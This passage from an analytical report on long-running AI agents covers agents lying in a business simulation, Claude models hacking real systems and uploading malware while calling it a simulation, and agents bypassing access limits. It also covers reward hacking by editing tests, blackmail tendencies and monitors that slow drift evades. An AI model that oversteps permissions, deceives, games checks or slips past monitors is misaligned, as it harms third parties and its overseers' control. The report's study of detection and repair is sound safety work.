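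Agents also don't need to be dishonest to do well. GPT-6 Astra, the top earner in September, never lied, while GPT-6 Sol, just behind it, lied to suppliers. Opus 4.8 behaved better than the Claude models before it and earned less than they did, but the later Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8 and lost to it in the Arena. A model that improves in one kind of conduct may not improve in another. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times but lied to suppliers and refused to refund customers.

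The setting encouraged some of this. For Claude Mythos Preview, the Arena's prompt included a threat to shut down agents that performed poorly, according to *Andon Labs*, a page in an online summary of that model's system card. The agents may also have taken the harm less seriously because the customers weren't real. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a payment since "customers are part of the simulation anyway".

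### When the simulation was real

That excuse is less reassuring after four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. In its assessment of 9 September 2026, Anthropic says all four happened during security exercises in which the model has to retrieve hidden text from a target machine. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

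In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python programs. Fifteen systems installed the software, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. The model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted that explanation and called the incidents closer to operational failures. By September Anthropic had concluded that the model was reasoning towards the answer that let it continue.

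Several tests led to that conclusion. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual tool results from the run to separate copies of the model, without the preceding text, and those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

The difference between the copies and the original suggests that the run's history made the model's judgement worse. Something similar happened to the vending machine agent that mistook a daily fee for theft because it had already decided its business was closed. But the copies also had no task to finish, so they had less reason to explain the evidence away. Anthropic's tests can't fully separate these explanations, and both may be right.

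The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and the agents stayed organised enough to do serious damage throughout. This is strong evidence against relying on incoherence to limit harm. It is much weaker evidence that the length of the runs caused the misconduct, since a longer run also gives an agent more opportunities to misbehave.

The other three incidents had different causes:

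- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, because the company shared a name with the fictional target. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to continue.
- An internal research model decided that it was on a replica of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. When Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the transcript, it usually carried on attacking, so stopping was partly luck.
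- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had tried to abandon its task and found no way to do so.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. It describes the problem as recklessness in pursuing the assigned task, along with biased reasoning about the evidence. The models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products, and the company considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

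Such incidents are rare partly because the circumstances that lead to them are rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. But when it recreated parts of the exercise, with no solution inside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time. They did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so the real-world rate could differ.

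Error-incoherence can also be a misleading measure of danger. By the formula above, it would be about 20% for Mythos 5 and 70% for the newer models, based on these figures. The newer models would therefore count as much more of a "hot mess", even though they do the same harmful thing less often.

### Working round an obstacle

Agents can also overstep on tasks unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of these cases: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that was behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

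Most of these cases were what Anthropic calls persistence, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the findings. When Claude couldn't finish a task as instructed, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. The cases described in detail came from ordinary work such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms.

A blocked task therefore clearly contributed to most of these cases, but there is much less reason to think that degeneration did. Looking for a second route when the first one fails makes agents useful on long tasks and lets them repair mistakes. But an agent that treats both broken links and deliberate restrictions as faults to fix can fail to tell them apart. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures, but also points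 out that users give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

OpenAI disclosed six cases of its own in September. In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient", according to Forlini (2026) in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. This sounds more like an agent loosening the terms it works under than one getting round an obstacle. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more cases, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

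A meltdown is usually easy to spot, since an agent that writes to the FBI about a $2 fee stands out in a log. In the critical incidents, the agents' actions may have looked much like normal work, which would explain why OpenAI took months to find them, although it is also possible that nobody was looking. Reasoning that justifies a harmful action can mislead the systems that monitor agents as well as the agents themselves.

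### Does cheating increase with length or difficulty?

Reward hacking, such as deleting a failing test, is a milder way of getting round an obstacle. If agents cheat mainly when they are stuck, they should cheat more often on harder tasks, even if their willingness to cheat stays the same.

Suppose an agent gets stuck on 5% of short tasks and 50% of long ones, and solves the rest honestly. When it is stuck, it cheats successfully a fifth of the time, so it cheats on 1% of short tasks and 10% of long ones. Because it also has fewer honest successes on long tasks, cheats make up about 1% of its apparent successes on short tasks and 17% on long ones. A developer who looked only at passing runs would see a much more dishonest agent on long tasks, even though its tendency to cheat when stuck is the same on both.

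The evidence on real agents is mostly indirect. The passing runs that METR's reviewers rejected are consistent with this, but the figure covers only tasks of more than eight hours, so it can't show whether rejections rise with task length. There is better evidence for an effect of length from DeepSeek v4 Pro, which made more edits to tests in persistent sessions than in fresh sessions on the same issues. But that is only one model, and not every edit to a test is cheating.

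Other results suggest that difficulty matters more than time. The agents that broke the rules when rebuilding a program began cheating before their first compaction, so they didn't need a long history to do it. Mythos 5's 80% rate of harmful action also came from an exercise with no permitted solution.

Pressure may also make agents more likely to cheat. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* reports that Anthropic's researchers found an internal pattern they called a "desperation" signal in an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The signal rose under pressure and made cheating and blackmail more likely. If repeated failure raises this signal, an agent could become more likely to cheat as a run goes on, and cheating would rise faster than in the calculation above.

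A fairly simple experiment could separate the effects of run length and task difficulty. Researchers could place the same impossible step near the start of some runs and near the end of others, and compare how often agents cheat. In a third group of runs, agents could reach the late step after many failures, to test whether the failures matter more than the length.

### Which failures fade and which may grow

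Meltdowns and crude repetition are much rarer in newer models, and so are the harms they directly cause. Better models are less certain to stop agents from losing their rules, because that also depends on the harness.

Breakdowns limit the harm an agent can do, and that limit weakens as breakdowns become rarer. The agents that broke down in early 2025 could hardly run their own businesses, so they had little ability to harm anyone else's. By 2026, agents could act on a mistaken or self-serving belief for many hours without breaking down. Better error correction helps an agent with whatever it is doing, including an attack it should have abandoned.

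Misconduct that comes from persistence or a flawed score may therefore grow. More capable agents can find more ways round an obstacle, and people give them harder tasks with more obstacles. Growth isn't inevitable, since GPT-6 Astra earned the most while staying honest, and Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5. But if agents met such situations a little under three times as often, that would cancel out the fall from 80% to 30%, and agent use could easily grow by more than that.

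For the best current models, competent misconduct therefore looks more dangerous than degeneration. Degeneration is still most dangerous where a single wrong action can't be undone, because an agent can do harm there without staying coherent for long.

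## Can a failing run be detected and put right?

The harm a failing agent does depends partly on how soon someone notices the failure, which the end of a log often doesn't show. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software, computer use and science. In 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own. In 38.5% of the runs with a mistake, the agent never noticed the first one.

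In software tasks, the next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. Part of that difference is probably because agents make more mistakes throughout hard tasks. But if one mistake makes the next even a few times more likely, detecting mistakes early is worthwhile.

### An alarm based on the choice of tools

*Beyond pass@1* proposes an alarm called the Meltdown Onset Point, the first step at which an agent's use of tools becomes disorderly. It takes the last five tool calls and calculates their entropy in bits, where *p* is each tool's share of the calls:

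H = −Σ p log₂ p

The alarm goes off when *H* is above 1.711 and higher than it was five steps earlier.

Suppose an agent reads a file, writes one, reads another, searches the web and runs a command. Reading has a 0.4 share of the calls and the other three tools have 0.2 each, so *H* is about 1.92 bits, which is high enough to set off the alarm. If the agent calls one tool five times, that tool's share is 1 and *H* is zero. An agent that uploads the same file 500 times will therefore never set off the alarm. Nor will an agent that alternates between two tools, since *H* then stays below 1.

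With five calls, *H* can take only seven values, and none lies between 1.52 and 1.92. The formula therefore raises the alarm when the last five calls used at least four different tools and were more mixed than the five before. An agent working sensibly can meet the first condition just by listing a directory, reading a file, editing it and running the tests.

On tasks that take a person over two hours, the alarm went off in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's. For six of the ten models, the rate never exceeded 2% at any task length. DeepSeek and MiniMax also had the best average scores on these long tasks. The paper attributes this pattern to strong models trying ambitious plans that sometimes spiral out of control, while weak models follow a fixed routine and fail without setting off the alarm. It describes the spirals partly as repeated calls to one tool with slightly different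 arguments, but such repetition would lower the entropy. A simpler explanation is that strong models use a wider range of tools.

The scores also suggest that many of the flagged runs weren't meltdowns. DeepSeek's long runs earned 0.87 of the available credit on average, but the average could not have been above 0.81 if every flagged run had earned nothing. The paper leaves its table of precision and recall blank, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Its harness stopped any run that made the same call with the same arguments three times in six steps, which removed the simplest loops.

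### Signals for loops and drift

Repetition needs the opposite alarm, which goes off when the text varies too little. The simplest version counts repeated phrases, as Pipis and colleagues did when they looked for a 30-token sequence that appeared 20 times. Another version compresses the agent's recent text with a program such as gzip and checks how much it shrinks. Gzip stores a repeated passage as a short reference to the first copy, so twenty copies of a product description compress to little more than the size of one, much smaller than twenty different descriptions would.

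Both methods miss an agent that repeats a point in new words. Embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, can help. If successive steps have nearly the same embedding, the agent may be looping, and if they move steadily away from the instruction, it may be drifting. But ordinary work can produce the same patterns. An agent that checks a server every hour repeats itself by design, and one that finishes coding and starts testing has moved on for a good reason. A loop alarm should therefore also check whether the results are changing.

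Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested a monitor that combines several of these signals. It turns each step into a list of numbers covering the text's wording, the model's uncertainty, and details such as errors and delays. The monitor learns from healthy runs to predict the next step, and then adds up how surprising each real step is:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − κ)

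Here *z* is the surprise at step *t*, and *κ* is an allowance for normal variation. Suppose *κ* is 0.5 and the alarm goes off when the sum reaches 5. A single step with a surprise of 2 adds only 1.5, which ordinary steps soon cancel. Ten steps in a row with a surprise of 1 reach the threshold. The sum can therefore detect a small, persistent change that no single step would reveal.

Dubey ran the monitor on agents with real tools, mostly after deliberately introducing a failure. The detection rates varied widely between the nine sets of runs:

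| Failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48–100% |
| Cascading tool errors | 17–100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86% in four of the five sets that had it |
| Garbled tool results | 5–50% |
| Wrong document returned | 0–20% |

Slow goal drift got past almost every monitor, because each step still looked like a natural continuation of the one before.

False alarms would make this monitor hard to use alone. In one comparison, it caught 54% of failures but flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs, or 17%. At those rates, if 5% of a company's runs fail, about six in seven alarms would be false. The monitor also has to be calibrated on healthy runs from the exact setup it will watch. When Dubey calibrated it on a Qwen model and used it on a Llama model, it flagged 75% of healthy runs and did no better than chance.

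Warning time was often short too. In a set of runs collected by other researchers, 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of first going wrong, and the monitor detected none of those failures. When at least nine steps remained, it detected about half. This kind of monitor may therefore work better on long runs than on short ones, if the failure develops slowly enough to leave time for a warning but fast enough to be surprising.

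Simple checks written for the task did much better. One recalculated the agent's stated total from its tool results, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures at first and 93% in 120 later runs. They raised no false alarms in the 127 healthy runs across both sets, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%. The checks worked because the tasks had a total to recalculate and a known list of required calls, which open-ended jobs usually lack.

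### Asking a model to find the mistake

When no simple check exists, a second model can read the run and look for mistakes. Rahman and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in each failed run, then asked six models to find it. The best model picked the right step in 27% of the software runs and 32% of the computer-use runs.

Finding roughly where a run went wrong may be enough to stop it in time. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 22% of failed software runs but came within three steps in 49%. However, the models read whole runs after they had ended, so they could use later consequences as clues, which a model watching a live run wouldn't have.

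Deciding whether a run had failed at all was easier, but the models still raised many false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of failed software runs, but the published figures imply it also flagged about 55% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17% of correct runs but caught just 32% of failures. Newer models may do better.

Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on the human labels. Scout chose among several finished attempts at each task but did not repair failed ones. On Terminal-Bench, this gave a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench the rise was smaller, from 75.6% to 78.0%. Most of Scout's training came from terminal tasks, which may explain the difference.

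Asking the agent how confident it is takes fewer resources. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models state their confidence at every step of research tasks. They measured how often a successful run had higher confidence than a failed one, where guessing would give 0.5. Halfway through a run, no signal they tested averaged above 0.60 on this measure, but confidence at the last step reached 0.85.

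The agents often switched lines of search, on average 8.5 times per run in one test, so their confidence halfway through was often about a line they later abandoned. Confidence halfway through was more informative in command-line tasks, where early actions are harder to undo, at 0.66 to 0.78.

### Starting again with handover notes

Detecting an error helps only if it is then corrected. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. These figures overstate how badly agents respond, because the sample excluded runs that recovered.

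One remedy is to give the work to a fresh agent without the old conversation. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes a harness built for this, in which a first agent turns the request into a list of features and writes a start-up script. Each later session works on one feature, runs the tests, writes a progress note and saves a version of the code. The next session can therefore rely on tested code and the feature list as well as its predecessor's assessment of progress.

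Anthropic reset the context because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work early when it seemed to be approaching its context limit, a habit that Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction didn't stop this, because the same conversation continued from a summary, but a full reset with handover notes did. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had this habit, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes resetting its context as "dead weight". The resets were no longer needed, but still used extra tokens, added delay and risked losing information.

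The case for resetting an agent after a meltdown is weaker. *Beyond pass@1* recommends a reset when its alarm goes off, but didn't test this. It also estimates that splitting long tasks into short ones would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8% to 92.9%, the model's rate on short tasks. That can't be right if every part has to succeed, because four parts at 92.9% each give about 74% overall, which is lower than the rate without splitting. Splitting helps mainly when a reliable check lets the agent repeat the parts that fail.

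### When a shorter history helps

Shortening the context helped in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, where it removed errors that the model might copy, but hurt in Mittal's, where it also removed working that the models needed. A calculation with invented numbers shows how both results can occur. Suppose an agent has 50 steps left, and a history full of mistakes has raised its chance of failing at each step from 1% to 3%. It has a 22% chance of finishing if it carries on, and 61% if it starts afresh with everything it needs. If a restart with incomplete notes always fails, a reset is worthwhile when the notes have more than about a 36% chance of being complete. If the history is clean and the chance of failing is still 1% per step, a reset has no benefit, and even a 10% chance of losing something essential would cut the chance of finishing from 61% to 54%.

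Compaction involves the same trade-off, and the harness has to discard material before anyone knows what later steps will need. Anthropic's hosted agents therefore keep a complete log of events outside the context window. The harness can fetch earlier events from it, such as those just before a particular action. Details missing from a bad summary can then be recovered, but only if something prompts the agent or harness to check the log.

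Reminding an agent of its goal is an easier remedy, but for a narrower problem. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, restating a lost rule more than halved the number of sessions in which the agent deleted emails. A reminder does less for an agent that can see its instruction but follows its own history instead, as Qwen3-235B did in the investment fund.

### A separate evaluator

Agents tend to praise their own work, so an engineer at Anthropic had a separate agent check it. In a test with Opus 4.5, a planner expanded a one-sentence request for a program for making video games into a specification. A builder then worked on one feature at a time, and an evaluator clicked through the running program and sent back a list of faults. A single agent given the same request produced a program whose game characters didn't respond to the controls. The three agents produced a playable game, but cost over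 20 times as much. The test was a single comparison that changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it how much the evaluator contributed.

The evaluator also needed a lot of adjustment. Early versions found real faults, but then rated them as minor and approved the work. The engineer had to read the logs and rewrite the instructions several times, and some faults still got through.

With Opus 4.6, the engineer no longer had to divide the work into stages. The builder worked coherently for over two hours on a music program, and the evaluator checked the program in rounds after the build instead of after every feature. The evaluator still found serious gaps, including a record button that didn't record. The engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth using only for work that the model can't yet do reliably alone. Newer models need less help to stay coherent, but their work still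 has to be checked to see whether it is finished.

### Going back to a saved state

Rolling back means returning to an earlier point in the run and trying again from there. Dubey did this with 55 wrong runs, returning each to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts:

| What the agent received after the rollback | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| An instruction to check its work | 36% |
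| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| The failed check and the values involved | 36% |

Trying again fixed some runs by luck, so the 16% is the right baseline. Only naming the failed check had a statistically significant effect after correcting for the number of methods tested. Across all 120 runs, this method raised the success rate from 52% to 73% without breaking any correct runs. The models were small and the tasks short, so the gain may be smaller or larger for stronger agents.

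Loops were harder to fix. When a tool was broken, the restored agent called it again and got the same bad result. The monitor helped by ending a loop after 10 steps instead of 30.

A rollback also fails if the agent would make the same choice again. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have repeated.

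Some actions also affect systems that a rollback doesn't restore. In one case from the same paper, an agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier step would not have changed the account name back. A restored agent can also repeat an action it has already completed, such as a payment, so the harness needs a separate record of what the agent has done in the outside world.

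Li and colleagues found that it was better to step in at the end of a research task than during it. Restarting after a low-confidence answer, and telling the agent that the answer was probably wrong, worked better than pausing to reflect whenever confidence fell during the run. This held for both models and all three benchmarks at a similar number of steps. Searching the web rarely changes anything, so a bad run does little harm beyond wasting time. An agent that can delete files or spend money shouldn't be left to finish a bad run, and a failed check is a better trigger for stepping in than low confidence.

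### Changing the model

A different model may solve a problem that the first could not, but it can also pick up the first model's habits from the transcript, as happened with the radio stations' catchphrases and in the simulated investment fund. It therefore has a better chance if it starts from clean notes rather than the full transcript.

Developers can also choose different models for different jobs from the start. *Long-running Agents* reports that Cursor preferred a GPT model to Claude Opus for long autonomous work, because Opus tended to stop early and take shortcuts. Cursor also uses separate agents to judge when a round of work is finished and when to restart. This is one company's experience with particular versions, so developers need to test the choice again whenever the models change.

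### A looping agent

Suppose the agent that maintains a shop's website has to upload 2,000 product photos. At photo 300 the upload fails, and the agent keeps retrying the same file. The Meltdown Onset Point doesn't flag this, because repeating the same call gives an entropy of zero. A counter for identical calls flags it at the third attempt. If the agent renames the file each time, that counter won't detect the loop, but a counter for identical error messages will.

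The harness should then pause the run and save its state, because the same signal can have several causes:

| Cause | How to tell | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The upload service is broken | A known good photo also fails | End the run and repair the service |
| A summary left out the 2 MB size limit | The limit is in the full log but not in the context | Put the limit back |
| The agent is copying its own failed attempts | A fresh agent with the same facts tries something else | Continue with a fresh context and handover notes |
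| The model can't work out how to shrink the photo | A fresh agent also gets stuck | Change the model or ask a person |
| The agent has already damaged the photo | The file differs from the original | Restore the file, then roll back the agent |

The first step is to test the upload service, because this takes one call and no change to the agent can help if the service is down. If the agent needs a fresh start, the harness should compile the list of finished photos from the website, since the old agent's notes may include uploads that never arrived. The new agent's notes should include the error message but not the old agent's theory about its cause. A note that the service is "rejecting all files" could start the same loop again, even after someone has fixed the service.
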